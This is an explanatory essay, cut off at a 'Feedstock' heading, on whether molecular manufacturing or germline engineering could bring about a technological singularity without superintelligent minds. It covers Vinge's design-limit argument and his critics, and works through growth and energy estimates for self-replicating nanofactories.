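# Could nanotechnology or genetic engineering cause a singularity without superintelligence?

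## What writers mean by a technological singularity

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology changes human life so quickly or so deeply that past experience is no longer a guide to the future. Most writers expect it to result from superintelligence, a machine or biological mind that far surpasses human minds. Some think other technologies could cause it without such a mind, usually genetic engineering or molecular manufacturing, a proposed way of building things by placing individual molecules. Writers disagree partly about engineering, biology and economics, and partly about what "singularity" means. They use the word in so many ways that two people can agree about every forecast and still disagree about whether a singularity is coming.

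### Where the idea came from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly, as 1/x does at zero. The mathematician John von Neumann is the first person known to have applied the term to technology, and the evidence is one sentence in an obituary. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. The sentence doesn't mention thinking machines or superhuman minds. Just before it, Ulam reports von Neumann's worry that humanity might lose its scientific curiosity and turn to entirely different things, so the subject seems to have been the general direction of civilisation.

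The link to intelligence came from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than humans can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good expected this to produce an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the twentieth century ended.

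The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, makes Good's argument easier to test by splitting it into three steps: there will be AI as intelligent as an average human; it will lead to AI more intelligent than any human; and that will lead to AI at least as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse. Each step holds only if nothing intervenes, such as a war or a decision to stop. Chalmers distinguishes this from a "speed explosion", in which minds only get faster. Suppose computer speed doubles every two years, and human-level AIs then take over the design work. Their first doubling takes two years. The next takes one year, because the designers now think twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so in theory infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers grants that physical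 limits would stop the process well short of that, though perhaps far above human speed.

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge applied the word "singularity" to these ideas in a 1983 opinion article, and ten years later gave it the meaning most people now have in mind. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, causing a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. He listed four routes: computers that wake up, large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so close that user and computer count as one superhuman mind, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He expected a sharp break by analogy with the gap between animals and humans. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection works, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by modeling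 the world in their heads and trying things out there. He reasoned that a mind that ran such models much faster would open a similar gap above humans. Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

### Taking the concept apart

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, a 1998 collection of comments organized by the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the word "singularity" covered at least three claims that can come true separately. They are that technological development becomes extremely fast ("verticality"), that someone creates minds beyond the human ("superintelligence"), and that nobody can foresee beforehand what comes after ("unpredictability"). Vinge appeared to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell which belonged to the definition. It was therefore unclear whether extremely fast progress and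 superintelligence would count as a singularity if the future turned out to be fairly foreseeable.

Bostrom wanted to remove unpredictability from the definition. Unpredictability is a very strong claim, since it means that nothing can be known about the later world, and anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the event go well. Vinge replied by reducing his position to two points: a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and progress would then become qualitatively harder to understand than past advances. He saw a vertical progress curve as only a likely side effect. He had borrowed the word "singularity" from physics for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed, and he did not mean that anything becomes infinite.

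Nine years later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who writes on the dangers of AI, divided ideas about the singularity into three schools in a post for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). Accelerating Change, the school of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological progress speeds up because advances help produce further advances. Its strong version adds that the curves are smooth enough to date future inventions. Event Horizon, Vinge's school, holds that minds better than human will make the future different in kind. Its strong version says the future then becomes absolutely unpredictable, because predicting a smarter mind requires being as smart, just as knowing where the chess computer Deep Blue will move requires playing at its level. In the strong version of Intelligence Explosion, Good's school, each improvement in intelligence triggers more than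 one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction. Yudkowsky complained that the strong versions contradict one another, although the modest versions support one another. For example, anyone who extends today's curve of computer power to the year 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both of the other schools.

Only Accelerating Change can do without smarter minds. A longer list leaves more room. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, collected nine meanings from the literature:

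| Meaning | What happens | Does it need minds smarter than human? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | No |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of further technology | No |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Yes |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates smarter-than-human intelligence | Yes |
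| Prediction horizon | Present knowledge no longer allows prediction | No, if change is rapid enough |
| Phase transition | Life shifts to a new form of organisation | No, though one version has AI succeed humanity |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability, until a crisis | No |
| Inflexion point | Growth passes its fastest moment and begins to slow | No |
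| Infinite progress | The rate of progress becomes infinite in finite time | No, but hardly anyone thinks it plausible |

Seven of the nine definitions do not require superior minds, but three of those seven are of little help to someone who expects nanotechnology or genetics to cause a singularity. In a complexity disaster, growth causes its own breakdown. Hardly anyone defends infinite progress. The inflexion point marks the start of a slowdown, and Yudkowsky objected that it is a definition without an argument, since nothing but the name makes that moment interesting. The other four are accelerating change, self-improving technology, the prediction horizon and the phase transition, and a technology that left human minds unchanged could in principle produce any of them.

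### The strict sense and the broad sense

Most of this variety comes down to two senses. In the strict sense, which is Vinge's, a singularity is the change that follows when technology creates minds smarter than human. In the broad sense it is any technological change so large that human affairs cannot continue as before, whatever the cause. (Chalmers also speaks of a "very strict sense", but he means speed and intelligence going to infinity, which Vinge never required.)

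Von Neumann's remark, as Ulam reports it, fits the broad sense, as does the "loose sense" that Chalmers records, in which ever faster change leads to unpredictable consequences. The clearest example is in the email discussion that followed the 1998 comments, where Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) argued over what the word should cover. John Clark, a participant, called artificial intelligence "only one path toward the singularity". He offered nanotechnology as another and perhaps quantum computers as a third, and added that one path is enough. Hanson replied that many people saw big, fast change coming, but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. Vinge conceded that others could reasonably use the word more broadly, but he reserved it for superhuman minds because he thought technical progress without them would level off.

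The broad sense would count farming and steam power as singularities, since each ended an older way of life for the people it reached, and singularities would then be a recurring feature of history. A stricter standard seems fair, and Vinge's comparison with the rise of humankind provides one that can apply even to a change in which no new kind of mind appears.

In 2026 heads of AI companies began to apply the word "singularity" to the present. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July that the world was in the singularity, but he described a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which is closer to accelerating change than to Vinge's break. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun that year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was only in its "foothills".

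### Four questions for any technology

A label this elastic settles little, so it is more useful to ask of each technology which of the underlying claims would come true.

One test for a singularity is whether growth speeds up lastingly, since a new technology can make many goods cheaper once without changing the later rate of growth. Sandberg reviews a simple equation that shows the difference, X′ = gX^φ, where X is the stock of knowledge, X′ is its increase per unit of time, g is a positive constant, and φ (phi) measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to create more. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential, and every doubling takes the same time. If φ is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. If φ is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and X reaches infinity at a finite date. With φ at 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last. No real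 quantity becomes infinite, but Sandberg argues that such a model may still be a good description of growth leading up to that date, until something it leaves out becomes dominant. For a whole economy, the usual measure is the growth of world output.

Whether the future becomes unpredictable depends partly on what causes the change. The Deep Blue argument applies only where people have to predict a mind better than their own. If humans still make all the decisions, any unpredictability has to come from the pace of change or from the number of things changing together. Prediction is also a matter of degree. In the 1998 discussion, Hal Finney observed that even a butterfly has a useful model of human beings, because it flees large animals, some of which would catch it.

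One test for a singularity is whether the human condition changes irreversibly. Of the tests, this is the closest to von Neumann's words and to Sandberg's phase transition. A period of very fast growth that ends in a richer version of the same society would fail it, but a slow change in what human beings are might pass. A catastrophe would also pass, since von Neumann's phrase that human affairs "could not continue" covers their ending in disaster. Vinge counted physical extinction among the possible outcomes.

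A singularity in the strict sense involves superhuman minds, whether the technology produces them directly or only supplies the means to build them. Which cases qualify depends on what counts as a mind. Damien Sullivan, another participant in 1998, noted that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747. He argued that companies and markets are already superintelligences, so in this respect the singularity had already happened. If organisations count, this criterion cannot distinguish between technologies, because every technology since writing has had superhuman minds behind it. The term "superhuman mind" is better kept for a single mind that outthinks any human.

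### The two technologies

Germline engineering means making genetic changes in eggs, sperm or embryos, so that the person who grows from them carries the changes and can pass them to descendants. Gene therapy on a patient's body cells, by contrast, normally affects only that patient. Embryo selection is a related method in which parents using IVF choose among several embryos by genome, without altering any genes. For traits that depend on many genes, they use a polygenic score, a prediction that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. The effects of germline engineering could be irreversible because they are inherited, but they would spread slowly, since a human generation takes decades. Germline engineering might also lead to a singularity in the strict sense, because biological improvement of the intellect was one of Vinge's four routes. But if it produced people far cleverer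 than anyone alive, they would be superintelligent, so this would not be a singularity without superintelligence.

Molecular manufacturing means building products using machines that position molecules with atomic precision. Writers also call it molecular nanotechnology or atomically precise manufacturing, to distinguish it from the everyday nanotechnology of fine powders, coatings and computer chips, which works at a similar scale without placing each molecule. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed the assembler, a molecular machine that could build almost any stable structure, including copies of itself. Later proposals centre on the nanofactory, a fixed, enclosed factory of molecular machines that could make products, including another nanofactory. Self-copying matters to this debate because an ordinary factory makes products at a steady rate, while factories that build factories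 can multiply. Molecular manufacturing is therefore the clearest candidate for speeding up growth without any increase in intelligence.

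## Why Vinge said nanotechnology alone would not be a singularity

Vinge's strict definition of a singularity requires minds smarter than humans, so molecular manufacturing alone would not qualify. Apart from the definition, he expected technical progress to level off if nobody created such minds, however good the tools became, though this forecast could be wrong.

In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that for him superhumanity is "the essence of the Singularity", and that without it people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Later in the essay, he described how this might happen. If machines cannot think, or if the brain is vastly more powerful than most researchers assume, computer hardware would keep improving for some years and then level off, because people could not automate the design work needed for further improvements. He wrote that people would probably see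 the result as a golden age, but that it would also be an end of progress.

Vinge discussed nanotechnology in 1998, in the exchange that Hanson organised. Bostrom had singled out superintelligence and nanotechnology as the two most important future technologies. By nanotechnology he meant mature molecular manufacturing, including assemblers. If it arrived without superintelligence, Bostrom expected very fast progress by today's standards, but no singularity, because designing complex machines or medical instruments would be a huge task and several years would probably pass before nanotechnology made most things. Vinge agreed that there would be no singularity, writing that tools and design problems would become so complex that progress as a whole would level off.

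The two agreed on less than it seems. Bostrom described a delay and Vinge described a ceiling. If Bostrom is right, the world changes how it makes nearly everything within years, and that rules out a singularity only for someone who expects a break within days or months. Bostrom was also more generous to the opposite case. He thought superintelligence without nanotechnology might still produce a singularity. Nobody would turn the Earth into a giant computer in a few days, but important features of the world could change radically in a very short time. (He expected either technology to lead to the other fairly soon, so he thought neither would be alone for long.)

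### The design limit

Vinge never set out the argument at length, but his remarks fit together like this:

1. Powerful tools remove the old obstacles to making things, such as cost, materials and precision.
2. What people can make then depends on what they can design. They do the simple designs early, so the remaining ones are harder.
3. Human ability to design complex systems stays roughly the same, and nobody can automate it without something like human-level AI.
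4. Progress therefore slows and levels off, though at a high level of wealth.

The limit that human design ability places on powerful tools can be called the design limit. An assembler, a machine that can build almost any stable structure, would still need instructions for each one. Instructions for a plain bar of diamond could be short because the same pattern repeats throughout. Instructions for a device that travels through the body and repairs damaged cells would require a great deal of knowledge about cells, which an assembler doesn't supply.

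The argument depends on the claim that human ability limits progress. Superintelligence would remove that limit, as Good's argument implies, because a better mind is also a better designer. Nanotechnology would improve manufacturing but not design ability, unless people used it to build a better designer.

### Stent's golden age

In the conference version of *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), Vinge cites a book by the molecular geneticist Gunther Stent, *The Coming of the Golden Age: A View of the End of Progress* (1969), for his remark about a glut of riches. Two Caltech scientists, Dickerson and Delbruck (1970), reviewed the book side by side, and their reviews give a good idea of how different Stent's reasoning was from Vinge's.

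Stent thought progress would end because of its own success. He argued that it depends on people with a strong drive to control the world around them, and that this drive thrives on insecurity. Once progress makes people secure, they raise children who have less of it. Stent thought this decline had begun in the West in the nineteenth century, and he saw the beat generation and the hippies as signs of where it was heading. He expected a few remaining strivers to keep the economy running while everyone else lived at ease, in a culture he compared with Polynesia's.

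Stent also thought the sciences were nearing their limits. Chemistry and biology would soon have no deep problems left. Physics had no natural end, but its experiments were becoming too expensive and its aims less clear. Mathematics had no end either, but Stent doubted that evolution had equipped the human brain for the mathematics of the future. This last point is the closest he came to Vinge's argument. Vinge borrowed Stent's idea of an end to progress but explained it differently. On the whole, Stent thought people would stop wanting progress, while Vinge thought they would still want it but be unable to manage the complexity.

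Vinge also cited Stent in support of his view. Stent had written that the development of transhuman intelligence would be enough to break his own forecast, but this leaves open whether some other development could also restart progress.

The book has held up poorly as a forecast, at least for biology. Three years after it came out, biochemists joined DNA from different organisms for the first time, which led to genetic engineering. The chemist Richard Dickerson also doubted the book's psychology. He pointed out that people in the Middle East took up farming around 9000 BC, which freed many of them from the daily search for food. Some may have spent the extra time resting, but the surplus also supported full-time craftsmen, then cities and writing, none of which a hunter could have foreseen. So wealth alone is a weak reason to expect progress to stop, and Vinge's forecast has to rest on the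 difficulty of design.

### Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law

Vinge stated the difficulty most precisely for computers. In the 1998 exchange, he imagined an essay written in 2050, when no machine has ever matched a human mind, explaining why this was obvious all along. He thought the likeliest explanation was what he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The Counterpoint is that the best possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware effectiveness.

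In symbols, S = k log₂ H, where H is the effectiveness of the hardware, S is the effectiveness of the best possible software, and k is a constant. Each doubling of H adds k to S, so hardware a thousand times better (about ten doublings) adds about 10k, and hardware a million times better adds about 20k. If hardware doubles every two years, software improves at a constant rate, and each doubling of S takes twice as long as the one before. This is the case where φ equals 0 in Sandberg's growth equation.

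The Counterpoint alone would give linear growth, which slows in relative terms but continues, so Vinge needed something more to get a plateau. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005), he suggested that if bigger computers bring bloated software and enormous failed projects, research in physics and materials also struggles, and then hardware stops improving too.

Vinge did not claim that the Counterpoint was true, and he called his own wording a bungle because he had given no way to measure how effective software is. The Counterpoint also needs some stretching to cover molecular manufacturing, which would make the power to build abundant as well as the power to compute. In both cases, the idea is that more raw capability doesn't bring a matching gain in what people can do with it. Alexander Chislenko, another contributor in 1998, gave an example. If programmers can imitate the mind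 of a small insect today, a million times more memory and speed will give them a lot of very fast insects, but getting beyond insects takes better design methods.

Vinge proposed testing the Counterpoint by watching how people build very large systems. If they kept to step-by-step engineering with predictable results, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If they turned to less predictable methods modelled on biology, a singularity was likely. By 2005 his examples included programming as an exercise in evolution, in embryology and in teaching, and he expected the results to use computing power more wastefully than any programmer of the day. By this test, later developments count against the Counterpoint, because the most capable AI systems are now neural networks, which developers train on enormous quantities of examples instead of writing out the rules. This doesn't strengthen the case for nanotechnology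 on its own, because progress in AI has loosened the limit, as Vinge said it would have to.

### A future of failed dreams

Vinge took the possibility of a plateau seriously. In the September 1998 email discussion among Finney and colleagues, he listed possible futures in order of likelihood. The first was a very fast takeoff from networks of many small computers, and the second was no singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity.

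Vinge's talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007) describes a future without a singularity, though he still considered the singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. In this scenario, software projects that try to use the growing power of hardware fail on a larger and larger scale, until the only option is to abandon them. Customers stop paying for hardware that nobody can use properly, so manufacturers slow their improvements even though no physical barrier prevents them. Materials science stagnates, partly because it no longer gets new generations of computers. Strong AI never arrives, and neither do other advances that would need something like AI to succeed fully, such as nanotechnology's general assemblers. Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams".

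Vinge's 2007 claim is stronger than the one he made in 1998. In 1998 he supposed that nanotechnology existed and argued that people would run out of designs for it. In 2007 he argued that the same shortage of design ability would prevent anyone from building assemblers in the first place. If he was right in 2007, molecular manufacturing could not cause a singularity before superintelligence because it would not exist by then.

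In the talk, Vinge also quoted "Edelson's Law", which helps explain what it means for riches to go unabsorbed. The law, named after Steve Edelson, holds that the number of important insights people are *not* having grows exponentially. Vinge attributed this to technology moving too fast for merely human minds to keep up. If progress slowed, people might have time to catch up.

Vinge sketched three long-term futures that could follow. One is nuclear war. Another is a golden age much like Stent's, in which population gently declines, everyone becomes well off, and people have thousands of years to go back for the insights they missed. In the third, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. He found these cycles much more plausible than the golden age, so even in his view life on the plateau would probably not stay comfortable.

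### Whether groups and software can get past the limit

Hanson disputed the idea that progress depends on what one person can grasp. He argued that even if each person can cope with only so much complexity, the same isn't true of people collectively. Groups already understand things that no member understands, and they run systems too complex for any one person to manage. He saw no reason why individual limits would halt progress without superintelligence. He was also unconvinced by the argument about a glut of riches. When Finney suggested in the email discussion that laboratories might one day produce new ideas far faster than society could absorb them, Hanson answered that economic growth had long been like that, with many more ideas than people can implement.

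This is a good answer to a claim about individuals, but groups have limits too. Sandberg pointed out in the same exchange that people have to specialise as knowledge grows, and a project that combines many fields needs specialists in all of them, so the smallest group that can keep developing technology gets larger. He guessed that a group able to do so indefinitely would be somewhere between a small nation and the whole world economy in size. Vinge's failing software projects are also group efforts, and they fail largely because of coordination problems. So there may still be a design limit, in the sense that design gets harder as projects grow, rather than becoming impossible at some point.

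The history of computer chips suggests how progress can get harder as tools improve. Hanson observed that computers and communications had for decades made engineers effectively much smarter, yet Moore's Law had not sped up, because their design tasks had also become harder. Ramez Naam makes a similar point in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. Intel, he writes, applies the brainpower of tens of thousands of people, and probably millions of processor cores, to designing better processors and better design software, and no runaway has followed. Chips did keep improving for decades while human minds stayed the same, which counts against Vinge's plateau, but the lack of acceleration also counts against the hope that better tools will make progress explode.

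Design software raises a harder problem for Vinge. He treated human design ability as fixed, but only unaided ability is even close to fixed. Sullivan gave a rough history of design aids in the 1998 email discussion. An unaided brain has to think of ideas, test them and remember them. Paper took over much of the remembering, and computers then took over much of the testing, which leaves people freer to think of ideas. Sullivan doubted that engineers could have built the chips of 1998 without using the previous generation, but he saw no reason for the process to become explosive.

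J. Storrs Hall goes further in an article for the Foresight Institute, an organisation founded to promote nanotechnology. He recalls that Drexler predicted in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that automated design systems would make possible nanosystems far too complex for human designers, whether or not the software had human-level intelligence. Hall thinks this came true so early that people now take it for granted. Designers could not produce today's complex engineered systems with pencil and paper. In the 1990s Hall wrote a program that designed a processor from a description of the instructions it should carry out.

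In that example, a person still had to decide which instructions the processor needed. For a cell-repair device, the equivalent decision would be most of the work, because nobody could describe what the device should do without understanding the disease. Still, a program could in principle design molecular machines better than any human and be no good at anything else. It would not be a superintelligence, which has to far surpass human minds in general. Together with nanofactories, such software could keep progress going well past the point where Vinge expected it to stop.

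Vinge might have answered that people working with such software would already be superhuman. He counted close partnership between people and computers as one route to the singularity, and in 1993 he thought that a PhD with a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. But this answer makes his claim impossible to refute, because anything that gets past the design limit would then count as a superhuman mind by definition. The claim is worth arguing about only if "superhuman" can be checked independently, for example if it means a single mind that outthinks any human in every area.

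### Words and forecasts

Vinge conceded to Sandberg that the word "singularity" had reasonable uses besides his own strict one. The remaining disagreement is therefore partly about what the word means, and no discovery about nanotechnology can settle that part. If assemblers remade the world economy in five years and no superhuman mind appeared, Vinge could say that no singularity had happened and someone using the broad sense could say that one had, without either being wrong about the facts.

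Vinge's forecast is different because events could prove it wrong. He expected progress to level off if people built working nanofactories while minds stayed human. Bostrom expected very fast progress in that case, with a lag of several years while people work out the designs, and Hanson saw no reason for a halt. The record so far is closer to Hanson's view than to Vinge's, though it comes from tools much weaker than an assembler.

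But even if Vinge's forecast is right, it doesn't exclude a singularity in the broad sense. Dickerson's example of farming shows why. After the first successes with grasses, beans, sheep and cattle, people domesticated few new species, and farming methods changed little for about ten thousand years. As late as 1700, by Dickerson's account, most people lived a peasant life that would not have seemed strange to an early farmer. Farming reached this long plateau only after it had changed how most people lived. Vinge never said how high his own plateau would be, but his talk of riches and a golden age suggests that it would be high.

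How much could change before the plateau depends on what people can do with the designs they already have. The design limit applies to each new kind of product, but not in the same way to making more of the same product. A factory that can build a copy of itself needs only one finished design, however long that design took.

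## How self-replicating factories could grow, and what stops them

A machine that copies itself needs energy, instructions and feedstock (raw material in a form it can handle). It follows the instructions to turn feedstock into parts, joins the parts into a second machine, and gives that machine a copy of the instructions so that it can make a third. John von Neumann worked out the basic scheme in the 1940s, but half a century later Hall complained in *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems* that nobody had produced even one detailed design for a physical self-replicating machine.

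The best-known sketch of a self-replicating assembler comes from Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints the passage. Drexler's assembler is a box with a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads a tape made of a bumpy polymer molecule and converts the bumps into arm movements and tool changes. Conveyors bring in molecules from the surrounding chemicals. Some of these power the motors, and the arm presses others onto the unfinished copy, where they bond on contact. To copy itself, the machine also needs extra arms, chemical processors and a simple computer.

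Drexler estimated that all these parts would contain under 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to leave a wide margin. Because a fast enzyme can process almost a million molecules a second, he assumed the machine could place a million atoms a second. At that rate, a copy takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. In general, the time to make a copy is g = s/(n·a), where s is the number of assembly steps in one machine, n is the number of working units in it, and a is the number of steps each unit performs per second.

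If every copy starts copying itself as soon as it is complete, the number of machines after time t is

N(t) = N₀ · 2^(t/T)

where N₀ is the number at the start and T is the doubling time. With one machine and a T of 1,000 seconds, ten hours allows 36 doublings, and 2³⁶ is about 69 billion. If only the original machine did any building, ten hours would produce 36 copies.

Drexler added that the machines would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two. Both figures are right. If the billion atoms are carbon, one machine weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kg, and the 69 billion machines of the tenth hour weigh a little over a milligram. A tonne is 5 × 10¹⁹ machines, which takes about 65 doublings, or 18 hours. Reaching the Earth's mass takes 138 doublings, or 38 hours. Drexler said the machines would outweigh the Sun and all the planets four hours after that, though it should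 be about five. He also pointed out that the bottle of chemicals would run dry long before then.

The time needed to reach a tonne depends far more on the doubling time than on anything else. If machines double every 17 minutes, starting with ten instead of one saves just over three doublings, or less than an hour. If each copy takes a day, reaching a tonne takes about two months, and if each copy takes a year, it takes 65 years.

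Growth with a fixed doubling time is exponential, which is the case where φ equals 1 in Sandberg's growth equation. Industry can already grow this way, because machine tools, mines and power stations help to make one another. Sandberg reviews models of an economy in which each sector buys its inputs from the others. If the sectors reinvest everything they produce, the economy grows exponentially, at a rate that depends on how much of each product goes into making the rest. A self-copying factory would therefore be new in how short its doubling time could be.

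### Assemblers and nanofactories

Small machines have to be numerous to be useful. Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, calculated that a single fabricator placing a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to build one gram of product. The early idea was to let the machines copy themselves until there were enough of them. Hall showed why a machine that does every job itself is poorly suited to making copies of itself.

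According to the formula for copying time, adding a second general-purpose arm to a replicator does not shorten the time if it also makes the machine twice as complex, because the machine works twice as fast but has twice as much to build. Specialised parts help because they can be both simpler and faster. Hall compared two extremes. A single robot arm of about 10 million atoms, taking its instructions from outside, would need 28 hours to copy itself, and its descendants would need 69 days to reach the ability to place 10²⁰ atoms per second, which he called macroscopic capability. A system of about a hundred molecular assembly lines, each making one kind of part such as gears or shafts, would contain 2 × 10¹² atoms. It could copy itself in 2 milliseconds and reach the same capability in 34 milliseconds.

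Drexler's own designs moved in this direction. His 1992 model, as Freitas and Merkle describe it, is a factory with ten stages of progressively larger machines, producing about a kilogram of goods an hour from small organic molecules. Phoenix's design is a box about a metre long, a metre wide and half a metre deep, containing trillions of small production units. Each fabricator makes a block 200 billionths of a metre across, and machinery joins eight blocks into one twice as wide, then joins eight of those, and so on until the product is about ten centimetres across. The factory would weigh 9.4 kg without coolant and produce 4 kg of diamond-like material every three hours.

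Making a second factory would take three or four of these cycles, or 9 to 12 hours. Phoenix included an extra cycle to replace parts damaged by natural background radiation. Building the first full-size factory from a single assembler would take about 40 days, if every design along the way worked the first time. Phoenix called the three-hour cycle "plausible, though not defensible", because nobody had designed the fabricator in detail.

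Phoenix and Drexler argued in a 2004 paper, *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, that free-floating replicators are unnecessary. According to its abstract, reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), nanofactories do not need to be able to move about, use natural resources or change by small mutations. Any single machine taken out of the factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) wrote that, given another chance, he would have introduced the subject sooner with a desktop machine that has a fan and small rubber feet. He blamed the older picture of free-floating replicators for the fear of gray goo, in which escaped replicators consume living things.

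Enclosing the machinery in a nanofactory puts people in control of its growth, which can still be exponential. A free-floating assembler in a suitable broth would multiply until something ran out. A nanofactory makes another nanofactory only when someone supplies power, feedstock and the instruction file, and chooses to make a nanofactory rather than a chair or a computer. So the formula still applies, but T depends on how quickly people want more nanofactories and can supply them.

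### Zeno's Factory

In Drexler's example, every generation takes as long as the one before. Hall noticed that it doesn't have to. If engineers have a better, more complex design, it is more efficient to use the existing machines to build it than to keep copying the old one.

Hall's example starts with the simple robot arm, which copies itself in 28 hours, and assumes that each new design is 5.8 times as complex as the last and copies itself in half the time. The fastest plan is to let each design double twice, then have the four resulting machines build one machine of the next design. For the first design, the two doublings take about 56 hours and building the next machine takes another 40, or about 100 hours in all. The next step takes 50 hours, the one after that 25, and so on. The total never exceeds about 200 hours, or a little over eight days (Hall says a week and a half), however many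 designs there are. Hall called this Zeno's Factory, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a finite distance into endlessly many shrinking steps.

In general, if the first generation takes time T₀ and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, with r less than 1, the total is

T₀ + T₀r + T₀r² + … = T₀/(1 − r)

If the first generation takes a year and r is 0.8, the limit is five years. If productive capacity also doubles with each generation, the first million-fold increase (20 generations) takes 4.94 years, the second three weeks, and the third less than six hours. In Sandberg's equation, this corresponds to a φ of about 1.32.

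Hall's arithmetic is the same as in Chalmers's speed explosion, except that the designers don't get faster and only the factories improve. Mathematically, then, a singularity doesn't need a superior mind. In a later article for the Foresight Institute, Hall called the result "a true singularity". He guessed that a nanofactory with more moving parts than a hundred-million-dollar factory of his day would be within a month of replacing the Earth's entire infrastructure with "one vast, integrated machine".

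No factory can copy itself instantly, but the series is useful for finding out what would stop the generation time from shrinking and how large the factories would be by then.

### A floor under the generation time

Copying can't be faster than the steps it consists of. For replicators that work by chemistry in water, *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (Mehta and Kondev, 2025) estimates the shortest possible doubling time from physical constants. The estimate takes the rate at which molecules can meet by diffusion and reduces it by the share of meetings energetic enough to cause a reaction. It assumes an ideal cell in which every protein-making machine copies itself, which requires forming 7,400 links. The estimated time rises steeply with the reaction's energy barrier, from about 10 seconds at 0.4 electronvolts to 480 seconds at 0.5 and thousands of years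 at 1. The fastest bacterium known, *Vibrio natriegens*, doubles in about 600 seconds.

This limit doesn't apply directly to Hall's machines, because they would move parts by conveyor instead of relying on diffusion. But the machines would have other limits, such as how fast solid parts can move. Hall's two-millisecond system already assumed conveyors running at 10 metres a second.

Any minimum generation time, however short, removes the singularity from the mathematics. In the five-year example, suppose that no generation can take less than a day. The generation time would reach that minimum after about 27 generations, a few days before the five-year limit, and from then on the factories would double once a day. This is ordinary exponential growth, but it is so fast that people living through it might not care about the difference. The minimum doesn't stop the growth, so other limits have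 to determine how far it goes.

### Power and heat

Thermodynamics sets a minimum on the heat released by copying. At the scale of molecules any process can run backwards, so a copy lasts only if forming it is much more likely than undoing it. This requires an increase in entropy, which usually means giving off heat. *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England, 2012) shows that each copy produces entropy of at least ln(g/δ), in natural units, where g is the replicator's growth rate and δ is the rate at which copies fall apart. Because this minimum is logarithmic, copying a million times faster raises it by only about 14 units.

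Practical machines would produce much more heat. Phoenix estimated 10⁻¹⁷ joules per atom, or about 2,400 of those units, allowing for friction, chemistry and computing. That is 140 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of product, so a factory making 4 kg in three hours would have to get rid of about 200 kilowatts of heat. Phoenix proposed pumping a liquid carrying tiny capsules of ice through the factory at nearly two litres a second.

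The heat becomes unmanageable at Hall's speeds. The 25th design in his series has a generation time of a few thousandths of a second, and it would weigh about 400 grams if each design is 5.8 times as complex as the last. On Phoenix's energy figure, copying it that quickly would take about 35 gigawatts, the output of some 35 large nuclear reactors. Hall expected energy supply to stop the series somewhere past the 25th design, but by this calculation it would probably stop sooner.

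Nanofactories would reach a power limit even without improving. The world's power stations produce about 3.5 terawatts on average, enough to run about 17 million factories like Phoenix's. One factory that copied itself every 12 hours would reach that number after 24 doublings, in 12 days. Growth would then depend on new power supplies. If the factories made their own solar sheets, which weighed 100 grams and produced an average of 40 watts per square metre, each new factory would need 500 kg of sheet. An existing factory would take more than two weeks to make that much. The doubling time would lengthen from half a day to about 16 days, still hundreds of times shorter than that of the world economy.

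Hall's one-month timescale fails the same check. The things people have built weigh roughly a trillion tonnes. Remaking that mass in a month, at Phoenix's figure for energy per tonne, would take slightly more power than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Diamond-like materials could be much stronger than steel and concrete, so the replacements might weigh far less. Even at a fiftieth of the mass, rebuilding in a month would take about 200 times as much power as humanity now uses. Rebuilding over decades would be less far-fetched.

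### Feedstock

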